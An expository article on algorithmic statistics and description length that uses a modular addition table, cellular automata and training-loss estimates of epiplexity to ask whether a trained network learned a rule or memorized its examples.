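# Telling whether a trained model learned a rule or memorized its examples

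## Rules, stored cases, and the split of data into model and noise

To train a machine learning model, usually a neural network, designers collect example inputs with the outputs they want, and an algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers until its outputs match. The model can match them by learning a regularity that generates the outputs or by storing each output separately. Both methods give the same results on the examples, but they differ on new inputs. Algorithmic statistics, a branch of mathematics that grew out of proposals Andrei Kolmogorov made in the early 1970s, makes this distinction precise by dividing a description of data into a model and noise. In this sense, the model states the regularity, and the noise is what has to be listed item by item.

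Addition modulo 113 is a convenient test case. The task is to add two whole numbers from 0 to 112 and give the remainder after dividing by 113, so 60 and 70 give 17. There are 113 × 113 = 12,769 such questions. Suppose two systems have each seen the right answers to 3,831 of them, about 30 percent. One system adds and takes the remainder. The other stores the 3,831 answers in a lookup table and outputs 0 for any question not in the table. Both answer every training question correctly, so testing them on those questions again cannot tell them apart.

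The usual remedy is to test on held-out data, examples that the designers keep out of training. On the 8,938 remaining questions, the adder is always right, while the table is right about once in 113 times, when the answer happens to be 0. But if the second system had a table of all 12,769 answers, it would pass every possible test within the task. The table would still be larger than the adder, which fits in a line of code.

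Freeborn (2026), in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, bases a philosophical account of machine understanding on this contrast between a lookup table and a compressed description. Freeborn argues that when a system memorizes, the length of its effective description grows with the number of examples. Once the system has found the regularity, the length depends on how complicated the regularity is, and further examples add little. We can therefore call a description a rule if it is much shorter than the list of cases it covers and also determines the answer for cases not yet seen. Memorization is holding information about particular training examples that the general regularity does not supply. Both definitions depend on the length of a description, which also needs to be defined.

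### Kolmogorov complexity

Write the data as a string x of zeros and ones. Its Kolmogorov complexity, K(x), is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints x and then halts:

K(x) = min { length of p : program p outputs x }

Grünwald and Vitányi (2008) give the standard examples in *Algorithmic Information Theory*. A string of 10,000 ones has low complexity because a short loop prints it. The only part of the program that grows with the string is the number 10,000, which takes about 13 bits. The first million digits of π look patternless but also have low complexity, because a short program computes them. But the shortest program for a string of coin flips is almost certainly about as long as the string, and amounts to an instruction to print the string as written.

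That last claim follows from counting. There are 2ⁿ strings of n bits, but fewer than 2ⁿ⁻ᵏ programs shorter than n − k bits. Each program prints at most one string, so fewer than one string in 2ᵏ can be shortened by more than k bits. For k = 10, that is fewer than one string in 1,024.

K(x) depends on the programming language, but only up to a constant, because a program in one language can be run in another by adding a translator whose length doesn't depend on x. A gap between hundreds of bits and tens of thousands therefore remains when the language changes, while a difference of a few dozen bits may not. K(x) also can't be computed in general, only bounded from above by finding a program that prints x. Aaronson's *In Defense of Kolmogorov Complexity* argues that the definition is still useful because it gives exact meaning to intuitions that would otherwise stay vague.

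### Two-part codes

K(x) by itself does not separate regularity from noise. A string of coin flips has the highest complexity there is, and nobody would say that it contains the most structure. To pull the two apart, algorithmic statistics splits the description in two. The first part names a finite set S of strings that contains x. The set is the model, and it stands for whatever its members have in common. The second part says which member of S is x. If S has |S| members, an index of log₂|S| bits is enough to pick one out. Hence

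K(x) ≤ K(S) + log₂|S| + O(1)

where K(S) is the length of the shortest program that lists the members of S, and O(1) stands for a constant that does not depend on x. Descriptions of this form are two-part codes.

Two choices of S are always available, and both explain x poorly. The set of all n-bit strings has a very short description, but it specifies only the length of x, so the index still needs all n bits. The set whose only member is x needs no index, but its description must include every accidental detail of x. Grünwald and Vitányi describe the first as underfitting and the second as overfitting. A good model lies between them. One test is whether the total is as short as the shortest single program for x, so that the inequality becomes an equality up to the constant. A set that passes this test is a sufficient statistic for x.

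A weaker test requires only that x be a typical member of S, meaning that no simple property singles it out from most of the others. Let S contain every string with a 0 in each odd position. A member whose even positions hold twice as many ones as zeros is not typical, because most members have about equal numbers there, so S misses a regularity. But typicality alone allows wasteful models. Vereshchagin and Shen (2016), in *Algorithmic statistics*, take the set of all n-bit strings and remove one random string y unrelated to x. The string x remains as typical as before, but naming the new set requires naming y. This adds n bits to the total length, none of which carry information about x, so measuring total length reveals the waste.

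Engineers have a practical relative of the two-part code. Rissanen (1978), in *Modeling by Shortest Data Description*, proposed choosing the model of a time series that minimizes the number of digits needed to write the observations down. The proposal became the principle of minimum description length, or MDL. For data D and a hypothesis H it says to minimize

L(H) + L(D | H)

where L(H) is the length of the hypothesis and L(D | H) is the length of whatever the hypothesis leaves unsaid about the data. Each extra parameter or special clause in H has to save more bits in the second term than it adds to the first. Practical MDL replaces Kolmogorov complexity with codes for a restricted family of models, say polynomials of each degree, and so its lengths can be computed. They are then relative to the family someone chose. Freeborn takes the inequality L(H) + L(D | H) < L(D) as the mark of genuine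 compression, L(D) being the cost of listing the data outright.

### The structure function and the minimal sufficient statistic

Many sets can serve as models of the same string, and Kolmogorov's way of surveying them was to put a budget on the model. Allow α bits for naming S, and ask how small a set containing x that budget can buy. The answer, as a function of α, is the structure function:

h(α) = min { log₂|S| : S contains x and K(S) ≤ α }

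The structure function gives the number of bits left to noise when the model may use up to α bits. *Orbits as Strong Models* (Banerjee, 2026) describes a typical curve. When α is near zero, the only available model is the set of all n-bit strings, so the curve starts near n. It reaches zero when α is about K(x), which is enough to describe the set that contains only x. In between, it can never fall below the line K(x) − α, because the resulting two-part code would be shorter than the shortest program for x.

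The curve also falls by at least one bit for every bit added to the budget. Vereshchagin and Shen show why by listing the members of S in order, cutting the list in half, and using one bit to record which half contains x. The model grows by one bit and the index shrinks by one bit, which moves information from noise into model without lengthening the total. This works for any set, but moving information from model back to noise is not always possible. For that reason, among models with equally short totals, the one with the shortest first part is preferred.

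The curve first touches the line K(x) − α at that model, which is the minimal sufficient statistic, the simplest set that captures all the regularity in x. To the left of this point, the model has too few bits to capture all the regularity, so the index still contains some of it. Any bits added to the model beyond this point only encode noise.

Three strings of 1,000 bits show how the curve sorts data.

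- A thousand zeros. The set containing only this string costs little more than the number 1,000, so the curve drops to zero almost at once. There is a short description and no noise.
- A thousand coin flips. The set of all 1,000-bit strings is already a sufficient statistic. The curve starts at 1,000, on the line, and slides down it one bit at a time. Spending 300 bits on the model buys the first 300 flips and nothing else.
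- Five hundred coin flips followed by 500 zeros. The set of all strings whose second half is zero costs only a few bits to name and has 2⁵⁰⁰ members. The curve falls from 1,000 to 500 as soon as the budget covers that short statement, then slides down the line to zero.

The strings have complexities of roughly 10, 1,000 and 500 bits, apart from small constants, but the minimal sufficient statistic is tiny for all of them. The coin flips contain a hundred times as much information as the zeros but hardly any more structure.

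The name for the amount of structure is sophistication. Koppel, in *Complexity, Depth, and Sophistication*, describes it as the size of the "projectible part" of a string's minimal description, which is to say the part that would go on applying if the string went on. Coin flips have none to speak of, because the first thousand do not help with the next. Vitányi, in *Meaningful Information*, gives a formula in which the model is a function f and the noise is an input d that makes f output x:

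soph(x) = min { K(f) : f(d) = x for some d, and K(f) + length of d = K(x) + O(1) }

Vitányi requires f to be total, meaning it halts with an output on every input. Without this condition, one could always choose a universal interpreter, a program that runs any other program, as the model and pass it the real explanation as input. This would be like treating the Python language as the regularity behind a table of sums and the program for adding as noise. Because the interpreter has a fixed length, the sophistication of every string would be about zero. Vitányi proves that, with this condition, the amount of structure is the same whether the models are sets, probability distributions or functions, up to a term logarithmic in the length of the string.

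*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) restates sophistication as the smallest complexity of a set in which x is a random element. This uses the weaker test, typicality, but does little harm, because Vereshchagin and Shen prove that whenever x is typical of a wasteful set, a simpler set without the waste also exists, again up to logarithmic terms.

Some strings have no simple model. Gács, Tromp and Vitányi, in *Algorithmic Statistics*, study strings whose minimal sufficient statistic is about as complex as the string itself. For these strings, the curve stays as high as possible until the budget reaches K(x), then drops sharply. Such strings provably exist, but Vereshchagin and Shen show that a program with access to coin flips has only a very small chance of producing one, so a designer who generates training data that way will almost never encounter one. Vereshchagin and Shen call the question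 of whether such strings occur in nature philosophical.

### An addition table in bits

The table for addition modulo 113 gives a numerical example of the split. If sender and receiver already agree on the questions and their order, only the answers need to be sent. Each answer is one of 113 values, so writing it down takes log₂ 113 ≈ 6.82 bits. The full table of 12,769 answers takes about 87,000 bits, and the training sample of 3,831 takes about 26,100.

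One line of Python can print the entire table in 58 characters, or 464 bits at eight bits a character. That is less than a fiftieth of the bits needed to list the sample, and it is only an upper bound, since some other program may be shorter. The program stays the same length as the sample grows, while a list of answers becomes longer than the program at about 68 entries (68 × 6.82 ≈ 464). With fewer entries, the list is shorter, so description length in this language gives no reason to prefer the rule.

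Now corrupt 5 percent of the sample. Choose 192 of the 3,831 questions at random and replace each answer with a wrong one, also at random. No short program prints the resulting list, because the errors follow no pattern. The rule is still there, and a two-part code can use it by adding a list of exceptions. Grünwald and Vitányi show how to price such a list, in an example about a string with a known number of ones: state the number, then give the index of the actual arrangement among all arrangements with that number. There are C(3831, 192) ways to place 192 errors among 3,831 questions, and the logarithm of that count is about 1,094 bits. Each wrong answer is one of 112 values, at 6.81 bits apiece, which adds about 1,307. The exceptions cost about 2,400 bits in all. (Writing out each position separately would cost nearly 1,200 bits more, since it would also record an order that does not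 matter.)

Adding the rule and about a dozen bits to state the number 192 brings the total to roughly 2,880 bits, about a ninth of the number needed to list the answers.

| Model of the corrupted sample | Bits for the model | Bits left to noise | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any list of 3,831 answers | a few dozen | 26,100 | about 26,200 |
| Addition modulo 113, with 192 exceptions somewhere | about 480 | 2,400 | about 2,880 |
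| Exactly this list | about 2,880 | 0 | about 2,880 |

These rows are points on or near the structure function of the corrupted sample. The curve starts at 26,100, drops steeply once the budget reaches about 480 bits, and then falls gradually to zero at about 2,880 bits. The last two rows have the same total, so they tie under ideal MDL. The minimal sufficient statistic is the smaller model, at 480 bits. The larger model also stores the errors, which are noise.

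The case for the rule weakens slowly as more answers are corrupted. With half of the answers wrong, the rule and its exceptions together take about 17,300 bits, well under the 26,100 for a plain list. With nine in ten wrong, they take about 25,700 bits, only 400 fewer than the list. At 95 percent, the plain list is shorter. A rule can therefore be present in data that mostly violate it, as long as the answers agree with it noticeably more often than the one time in 113 expected by chance.

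### Three questions about a trained model

All of these figures describe a list of answers, and they would be the same if nobody had trained a network on it. To draw conclusions about a trained model, we have to separate three questions: whether the data contain a rule, whether the model has learned one, and whether that rule is the one the designers wanted.

In principle, algorithmic statistics can determine whether data contain a rule. Its answer describes the data and can differ from their true source. Vereshchagin and Vitányi, in *Kolmogorov's Structure Functions and Model Selection*, imagine 100,000 flips of a fair coin that all come up 0. The true source is the fair coin, but a method that gave it as the explanation for those zeros would be a bad one. They argue that the aim is to model the data as well as possible, since in practice the true source may not be among the candidates.

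What counts as noise is also partly a choice. A common example is a record of planetary observations, which one can compress into the law of gravity and a remainder. Vitányi puts the settings of the observations into the model and leaves only measurement error as noise, but in his paper with Vereshchagin the settings go into the remainder. Gács and colleagues make the same point about a painting, where the relevant information may be the image, the brush strokes or even finer detail, depending on what interests the viewer. The mathematics fixes the split only after someone has decided how to encode the object as a string.

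A model can store data that contain a rule as a lookup table, so finding a rule in the data doesn't show that the model learned it. Suppose three systems are trained on the corrupted sample. The first has the rule and a list of the 192 exceptions, and scores 100 percent on the training questions. The second has a table of all 3,831 answers and also scores 100 percent. The third has only the rule and scores 95 percent, because it gives the correct sum where the sample has an error. The table therefore scores higher than the rule alone on the training questions, but lower on clean held-out questions. Training accuracy can also stay the same while what the model has learned changes. In grokking, a network that has long since fitted its training examples begins, often suddenly, to succeed on held-out ones.

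Description length sets a minimum on the information a model must contain. Any system that reproduces all 3,831 corrupted answers has to hold at least about 2,400 bits about the errors, however it works inside, because a smaller system would itself be a shorter description of them. If every answer were random, the minimum would rise to the full 26,100 bits, and a perfect training score would prove memorization. For clean data the minimum is a few hundred bits, and there is no maximum. A network with millions of parameters has room for the rule, the table, or both, and the description length of the data doesn't show which of them it learned. Finding out requires a measure that depends on the trained model. *How much do language models memorize?* (2025) uses such a measure, comparing the length of a description of the data with and without the trained model as an aid.

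A model can also learn a real rule that its designers did not intend. Suppose they happened to train it only on pairs whose sum is below 113. On these 6,441 pairs, about half of the table, ordinary addition gives the same answers as addition modulo 113, so nothing in the data shows which rule the designers intended. A model that learned ordinary addition would have a rule much shorter than the list of examples. It would answer every training question correctly, and every held-out question from the same half of the table, but it would get the other 6,328 questions wrong. Description length favors this unintended rule, because a program for ordinary addition can leave out the step that takes the remainder.

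Freeborn raises the same problem for image classifiers that rely on texture or background. These features correlate with the right label in the training images, so using them compresses the data. Freeborn says such a system "compresses noise rather than signal". In the terms of the addition table, we would instead say that it has found an unintended rule. The distinction matters in practice because a system that has memorized its examples tends to fail on any new case, while one with an unintended rule can pass a large held-out test and fail only when it gets a different kind of input.

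Many systems fall between a pure rule and a pure table. Freeborn expects most real systems to combine pockets of stored cases with learned regularities, and regards lookup as a sensible strategy in narrow domains. Long multiplication on paper is a familiar mixture, since it uses a rule for aligning and carrying along with a memorized table of one-digit products. The data may also lack a sharp division between regularity and noise. The corrupted addition table has a single steep drop in its structure function, at the point where the budget is large enough for the rule. *Understanding LLM Behaviors via Compression* (2025), which applies the structure function to the text that language models learn from, raises the question of what in the data would make the curve follow a power law instead. Such a curve falls steeply at first and then more gradually, as larger models pick up regularities that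 each cover fewer cases. Near the far end, describing a regularity that covers three or four sentences takes nearly as many bits as describing the sentences themselves, so learning it differs little from storing them.

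## Why the ideal split cannot be computed, and what limited observers can measure

Vereshchagin and Shen consider a dusty, scratched old recording, digitized as a string x. A natural two-part description puts the original sound and the general character of the noise (its intensity and spectrum) in the model, and the exact noise in the second part. If that model were the minimal sufficient statistic, one could restore the sound by finding that statistic. But no program can find the minimal sufficient statistic of every string, and for most recordings it would not contain the music anyway.

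### Evidence that works in one direction

We can find an upper bound on K(x) by running all programs side by side, a few steps at a time, and noting the length of each one that prints x and halts. The shortest length so far is the bound, and it can only improve. But some shorter programs will still be running, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can solve the halting problem of telling which programs eventually halt.

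No program can compute K for every string. Suppose one could. A second program could then go through all strings in order and print the first one whose complexity exceeds some large threshold, say a billion bits. It would need only the code for K, a few extra lines and the number one billion, so it would be far shorter than a billion bits. But a string with complexity above a billion bits can't be printed by a program that short, which is a contradiction.

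Compressing data can therefore prove that they contain a regularity, but failing to compress them doesn't prove that they lack one. The 58-character program for addition modulo 113 proves that the table of answers contains a regularity, no matter how the program was found. A failed search may have missed a short program. Bédard and Bergeron (2022), in *An Algorithmic Approach to Emergence*, point out that a search based on digit frequencies would miss the short program for π if every digit is equally common, as mathematicians conjecture.

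Observers can still compare rival models. Vereshchagin and Shen imagine several scientists who each propose a set containing x and a program that lists the set. None of them can prove that their set explains every regularity in x, because the proof would need a lower bound on complexity. But each can state the length of the resulting two-part code, and everyone can check it. The set that gives the shortest code is the best explanation so far, though someone may later find one that gives a shorter code.

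Lower bounds on K(x) cannot in general be computed, and Gregory Chaitin showed in 1974 that they cannot in general be proved either. For any sound system of axioms whose proofs a computer can check, there is a constant L such that no proof in the system shows K(x) > L for any particular string x. The argument resembles the one above. A program could list all proofs, stop at the first one that establishes K(x) > L for some x, and print that x. Its length is the size of the axiom system plus the few bits needed to write L. If L is larger than this total, the program would describe x in fewer than L bits, and the sound system would have proved something false.

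*From Entropy to Epiplexity* applies the theorem to sophistication. A string with more than L bits of structure also has complexity above about L, so although such strings exist, no one can prove that a particular string has that much structure. On typical machines L is often no more than a few thousand bits.

Knowing where the data came from can make up for some of this. Nearly all strings are incompressible, so if an experimenter flips a fair coin 10,000 times, the chance that any program shortens the result by more than 20 bits is below one in a million. The experimenter could not reach this conclusion from the string alone, without knowing that a fair coin produced it.

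Short data are also a problem because the theorems hold only up to error terms. Besides the constant that depends on the programming language, many results allow an error proportional to log n. Bédard and Bergeron treat such terms as very small for a sizable data set, and for a billion bits the logarithm is only 30. But the break-even point of 68 entries for the addition table holds only for Python. It would be lower in a language with a built-in command for modular tables. The theory doesn't single out any language, so it can't determine whether, say, 50 entries are enough to favor a rule.

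### Models that tie

Even someone who could compute K would face ties between models. Let x be 1,000 coin flips. One model contains every 1,000-bit string with the same first 500 bits as x, and another contains every such string with the same last 500. Each model takes about 500 bits to describe and leaves 500 bits for the index that picks out x, so both lie at the same point on the structure function. Vereshchagin and Shen point out that the two models contain different information, since the halves of a random string are independent. Ties like this can occur wherever the structure function has slope −1, because it does not depend on which bits move from the index into the model.

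The ties disappear where the curve has just fallen steeply. Vereshchagin and Shen show that all the best models at such a point carry the same information, meaning a short program can turn any of them into any other. For the recording, this suggests that if the curve dropped steeply once the budget was large enough for the music, every best model of that size should contain the same music.

### A best model that is about halting programs

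Their Proposition 19 removes that hope. The argument constructs a competing model for x that has nothing to do with sound.

Suppose m is at least the complexity of x. If we run all programs of up to m bits in parallel and list each string when a program first prints it, the list eventually contains every string of complexity at most m, including x. The number of strings on the complete list, Ω_m, is within a constant factor of 2ᵐ, so it takes about m bits to write down, and no program much shorter than m bits can compute it.

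Anyone who knew Ω_m could run the list until it had Ω_m entries and then stop, certain that every missing string has complexity above m. No program can do this for every m without help. Ω_m therefore contains about m bits of information about the halting problem. Its first i digits contain essentially the same information as the smaller number Ω_i.

The list can be cut into pieces whose sizes are powers of two, following the binary digits of Ω_m. If the list has 13 strings, for example, the binary form is 1101, or 8 + 4 + 1, so the pieces are the first eight strings, the next four and the last one. If x is the tenth string, it lies in the piece of four, and that piece is a model of x. The leading digits 11 are enough to identify this piece, because they show that a piece of eight comes first and a piece of four follows. A program can then list strings until 12 have appeared and keep the last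 four.

Naming a piece with 2ʲ members takes about m − j bits, and the index within the piece takes j bits, for a total of about m. When m is close to the complexity of x, the piece is a sufficient statistic. Vereshchagin and Shen also prove that for any model of x, some piece of such a list is at least as simple and gives a total at least as short, up to logarithmic terms. A short program computes this piece from the original model.

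This applies to a minimal sufficient statistic of i bits, at a point just after a steep fall. The matching piece is equally good, so by the result on ties the two contain the same information. But a piece that takes i bits to name contains the same information as the first i digits of Ω_m, and therefore as Ω_i. Those digits depend on i and the programming language, not on the recording. Restoring two different recordings this way could therefore give the same information. Vereshchagin and Shen write that this "looks like a failure".

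Random processes hardly ever produce non-stochastic strings, which are strings with no simple good model. If every good model of x needs i bits, where i is much larger than log n, then x shares about i bits of information with Ω_n. For any fixed string, a random process produces something that shares d bits with it with probability only about 2⁻ᵈ. So a process without access to Ω_n will almost never produce a string with a large minimal sufficient statistic.

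An ordinary recording therefore almost certainly has a very small minimal sufficient statistic, which describes little more than the kind of sound file it is. Details that vary by chance from one recording to the next can move from the model to the index without lengthening the total, so the melody goes into the index with the scratches. The modulus in the addition table can move in the same way. "An addition table for some modulus below 1,000, with 192 exceptions" is a slightly simpler model than one that specifies 113, and its index is slightly longer. The model a listener wants, this melody with any scratches, lies on the stretch of slope −1, where it gives the same total length as models that fix half of the melody and half of the scratches.

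### Restricting the models

One reply is to choose a family of allowed models in advance. Vereshchagin and Shen work through the example of Hamming balls, each of which contains all strings that differ from a central string in at most r positions. For the recording, the center would be the undamaged signal and r the number of damaged bits. An arbitrary piece of the list of printed strings usually isn't a ball, so the Omega construction no longer supplies a competing model. Much of the theory still holds if a program can list the family and a few smaller members can always cover a larger one.

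Restricting the models to one family can hide structure. Vereshchagin and Shen construct a string that belongs to a simple set whose members are spread so widely that no ball of a certain radius contains more than a few of them. The string has an excellent model among all sets but no good one among balls, so a failure to find structure applies only to the chosen family. Their theorem on which curves can occur is also less precise for restricted families, where it holds only up to a multiple of √(n log n) bits. For a string as long as the corrupted addition sample, that expression is about 620 bits, more than the 480-bit model containing the rule.

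Another approach allows any set as a model but has a stricter requirement for how easily a good model can be computed from the data. A model of x is strong if a short program computes it from x and also halts on every other input. The set of all strings with the same first half as x is strong, because any string can be cut in half. The pieces of the list need not be strong, because a short program that finds the right piece by generating the list until x appears would run forever on a string that never appears. A strong model can also be defined as a class in some simple scheme that sorts strings into non-overlapping classes.

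Vereshchagin and Shen report a theorem by Alexey Milovanov showing that the requirement can separate the two kinds of model. For some strings, there is a strong model at a certain point on the curve, but every piece of a simply generated list is either not strong or far from that point. Also, if A is a strong minimal sufficient statistic of x, a short program that always halts can compute A from any other sufficient statistic of x.

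Requiring models to be strong has limits. Vereshchagin and Shen prove that there are "strange" strings for which, at some budgets, the best model is far better than any strong one. The requirement also doesn't break the tie between the halves of a random string, since taking the last 500 bits is as easy as taking the first 500. Its definition still uses K, so no program can apply it in general.

### Limiting the computing time

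Kolmogorov noted in his first paper on complexity that K does not count the effort of turning a program into its output. He announced a further paper on the subject but never published it. Limiting the running time makes complexity computable. To find the shortest program that prints x within t steps, one can run every program up to a given length for t steps and check which ones print x. This search always ends, though it may take impossibly long.

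A time limit also excludes the cases that cause the trouble with Omega. According to *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, the running time of the best program grows faster than any computable function as sophistication rises. No physical computer could run such programs.

Adding a time limit to the definition of K is not enough. A pseudorandom generator is a program that stretches a short random seed into a long string that no fast test can distinguish from coin flips. It might turn a 256-bit seed into a million bits. The generator and seed together form a short, fast program for the output, so the output's time-limited complexity is still low. But someone who sees only the output can't find the seed in any reasonable time or predict the next bit noticeably better than by guessing, so the string is noise to them. The paper also shows that adding a time limit to sophistication in the obvious way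 makes every string's sophistication trivial.

*From Entropy to Epiplexity* therefore changes what the first part of the code has to do. The data become a random variable X, which in machine learning stands for a whole dataset, and the model becomes a program P that assigns a probability to every possible value of X. Within T(n) steps, where n is the length of the data in bits, the program must be able to compute the probability of any given string and to draw a random sample. Among all such programs, let P* be the one that minimizes the expected length of a two-part code:

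|P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)]

Here |P| is the length of the program in bits, and E is the average over X. The second term is the average number of bits needed to specify the data once the program is known. If several programs tie, P* is the shortest. The two parts of the best code have separate names:

S_T(X) = |P*|  and  H_T(X) = E[log₂ 1/P*(X)]

S_T is epiplexity, the amount of structure available to an observer with time limit T. H_T is time-bounded entropy, the amount that looks random to that observer. For n coin flips, no program does much better than one that assigns every string the same probability, so S_T is a small constant and H_T is about n. For a string that alternates zeros and ones, both are small.

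The main theorem about noise concerns a generator that stretches k bits into n. Let ε(k) be the largest advantage that any fast test has in telling the output from coin flips. "Fast" means that the running time grows no faster than a polynomial in the length of the input. For observers with polynomial time limits,

n − 2 − nε(k) < H ≤ n + c  and  S ≤ c + nε(k)

where c is a constant and ε(k) is negligibly small for a good generator. Nearly all of the output is noise, although Shannon's entropy, which puts no limit on the observer's computing power, is only k bits.

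The proof turns any successful model into a test that breaks the generator. Suppose a fast program assigned probabilities that shortened the output by t bits. Checking whether the program saves at least t bits on a string would then be a fast test. At most a fraction 2⁻ᵗ of true coin-flip strings pass it, because probabilities cannot add up to more than one. The generator's output passes with a probability at most ε(k) higher. Adding up these chances for all t from 1 to n shows that the average saving is at most about 1 + nε(k) bits, so the noise term must be close to n. The total can't exceed n + c, since the equal-probability program achieves that, so the model term must be very small.

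The result depends on the existence of pseudorandom generators, which modern cryptography assumes but nobody has proved. If they exist, the answer to the first of the three questions, whether the data contain a rule, depends on the observer. An observer with unlimited computing power can find a short program that produces the generator's output, while a network trained in a realistic amount of time could fit that output only by storing it.

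There is much less theory about large amounts of structure. Assuming that one-way functions exist (functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse), *From Entropy to Epiplexity* proves that some sequence of random variables has epiplexity growing at least in proportion to log n. The proof is a counting argument and gives no example. Logarithmic growth is also very slow, since log₂ n is only about 40 for a trillion bits. The paper acknowledges that this is far below the power-law growth seen with some natural data, so the case that real datasets contain a lot of structure depends on measurement.

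### Estimates from a loss curve

Nobody can search all fast programs for P*, so researchers search among neural networks. Any network they find gives an upper bound on the total S_T + H_T, but that bound doesn't determine how the total divides between the two terms. A better program might use a longer model to remove more noise, or replace a long model with a short one.

The size of the network's stored parameters would greatly overstate the information in them, especially for a large network trained on little data, so the paper describes the training process instead. The simpler method, prequential coding, needs only an ordinary training run. The network reads the data in small units called tokens and predicts each one before training on it. If the network at step i gives token Zᵢ the probability Pᵢ(Zᵢ), encoding the token takes log₂ 1/Pᵢ(Zᵢ) bits, which is the network's loss on that token.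 A receiver who starts with the same untrained network can decode each token and make the same training update, so the two networks stay identical. The sum of the losses is therefore the length of a code for the data and the final network together.

To isolate the network, the method subtracts the number of bits the same data would take under the final network P_M:

S ≈ Σ ( log₂ 1/Pᵢ(Zᵢ) − log₂ 1/P_M(Zᵢ) )

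On a plot of loss against training, this is roughly the area between the curve and its final level. Suppose the loss falls in a straight line from 10 bits per token to 4 over the first million tokens and then stays there. The area is a triangle measuring ½ × 6 × 1,000,000, or three million bits, and it doesn't grow if training continues. Coin flips give no area because the curve is flat, and a repeating pattern gives very little because the curve drops at once.

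The subtraction is a heuristic. Each of the two code lengths is only an upper bound on a complexity, and the difference between two upper bounds needn't be an upper bound on the difference between the complexities. The theorem behind the subtraction also ignores running time, so a program of the estimated length may be too slow. Qiu, Finzi and colleagues (2026) add in *Requential Coding* that the heuristic gives no way to compress and recover the network.

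### Estimates from a teacher and a student

Requential coding gives a way to recover a network. It uses a teacher network, which usually trains on real data, and a student network, which trains only on samples it generates itself. At each step, the student generates numbered candidate samples from a random seed that the sender and receiver share. The sender picks one by a rule that makes the chosen sample follow the teacher's probabilities, and transmits only its number. The student then trains on that sample. With the starting network, the seed and the list of numbers, the receiver can repeat the process and get exactly the same student without having the teacher.

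Each number costs about KL(Q‖P) bits, where Q is the teacher's distribution and P the student's. This quantity, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average number of extra bits needed to encode samples from Q with a code designed for P. If teacher and student agree, the first candidate will do and the cost is close to zero. If the divergence is 3 bits, the sender has to look through roughly 2³ = 8 candidates. The total over training is the length of the student's code:

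S ≈ Σ KL(Qₜ‖Pₜ)

A large batch of text may have a divergence of thousands of bits, which would require a sender to search an impossibly large number of candidates. Qiu and colleagues instead measure the code length without sending anything, by sampling directly from the teacher and adding up the divergences. This takes about 2.33 times the computation of ordinary training.

The code describes the student, which only approximates the teacher. On four groups of datasets, *From Entropy to Epiplexity* found that the prequential estimate was usually several times as large as the requential estimate, but that both estimates ranked the datasets similarly, especially within a group. The loss curve may therefore be adequate for comparing similar datasets, but its value in bits is not very reliable.

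### What the measurements found

The clearest experiments in *From Entropy to Epiplexity* use elementary cellular automata. Each is a row of cells containing 0 or 1, in which a fixed rule sets every cell's next value from its own value and those of its two neighbors. There are 256 such rules, so eight bits are enough to name one. Networks were trained to predict what a random row of 64 cells would become after 48 steps. Under rule 15 they learned this quickly, and both epiplexity and entropy were low. Under rule 30 the loss did not improve, so all the information was estimated to be noise. Under rule 54 the loss kept falling throughout training, and epiplexity was high. The unlimited observer would see almost no difference between the three datasets, since each comes from an eight-bit rule applied to random rows.

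A second experiment with rule 54 compared networks that predicted the final row directly with networks that could write out the intermediate rows. At small computing budgets, direct prediction gave the shorter total code, and its epiplexity rose with the budget. The paper attributes this rise to the network learning more about the patterns that travel along the row and collide. Above a certain budget, the step-by-step network suddenly did better and the estimated epiplexity dropped sharply, probably because the network had found the simple rule and was applying it repeatedly. The estimate was highest while the network relied on a collection of shortcuts and fell when a shorter rule replaced them, so higher epiplexity does not show that a network has found the rule that generated its data.

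A network may also need to learn to estimate something that the program generating its data never has to estimate. In one task, a program drew a random table of how likely each of eight symbols was to follow any given symbol. It hid part of the table and printed the rest with a sequence generated from the full table. To predict the sequence well, a network had to use the visible part and estimate the hidden part from the symbols so far. Networks learned to do both, and estimated epiplexity was higher when part of the table was hidden than when all or none of it was.

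The order of the data matters too. The paper compared networks trained on chess games written with the final position either after the moves or before them. Reconstructing the moves from the position is harder than working out the position from the moves, which is routine. Putting the position first gave both higher entropy and higher epiplexity at larger computing budgets. After further training, the two groups did equally well on chess puzzles, but the position-first group was clearly better at judging which side was ahead.

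Among the natural datasets, web text had the highest epiplexity, followed by chess games, then small images. More than 99 percent of the information in the images was random, mostly exact pixel values. Qiu and colleagues later found the same order for text and images using the full requential method on datasets of five billion tokens each. Random strings and simple repeating strings both gave very short codes.

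In that comparison, each network saw its data only once, to keep it from memorizing random details. Qiu and colleagues also trained a network repeatedly on the same 100 million tokens. The code grew with each pass, but a bound on test loss that they calculate from the code length was best after about one pass. They interpret the later growth as memorization. The code length therefore measures everything the network has absorbed, whether rules or individual examples, so it measures structure only when the data are fresh. It also never shrinks, even when the network forgets something.

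### Whether more structure helps on new tasks

*From Entropy to Epiplexity* proposes that data with high epiplexity should prepare a network for tasks that differ in kind from its training, because the network can reuse what it has learned. The paper states that high epiplexity does not guarantee this, since epiplexity measures how much structural information a network extracts, and that information may be irrelevant to the new task. The chess results fit this description, with an advantage on one task and none on the other.

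In *Epiplexity Guided Data Selection and Generation for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2026), Su, Potapczynski and colleagues tested the hypothesis, which they called "largely untested". Their group overlaps with the original one. They trained a separate network on each of five kinds of text and compared the text's estimated epiplexity with the network's average score on seven tasks. The correlation was 0.88, but with only five points the p-value was 0.05, so the result is suggestive at best.

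They then used epiplexity to choose training data. Their method predicts which source of text will add the most epiplexity next and samples more from it. Networks of 1.3 billion parameters trained this way averaged 43.3 percent on ten tasks, compared with 42.8 percent for the best earlier selection method and 42.2 percent with no selection. For networks about a tenth of that size, the lead over the earlier method was only 0.1 points. In another experiment, they rewarded a text generator for raising the epiplexity of a second network's training data. The second network scored 76.7 on a set of language tasks, compared with 76.0 when the generator had no such reward. Su and colleagues regard the differences between the generators as small relative to the variation between runs. They also note that their networks were small and that they maximized a stand-in for epiplexity, with no proof that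 this maximizes epiplexity itself.

Such stand-ins are necessary because the standard estimates need a whole training run. *Compositional Objectives* (2026) points out that neither prequential nor requential coding naturally gives a per-batch signal that takes little compute and that training could optimize directly.

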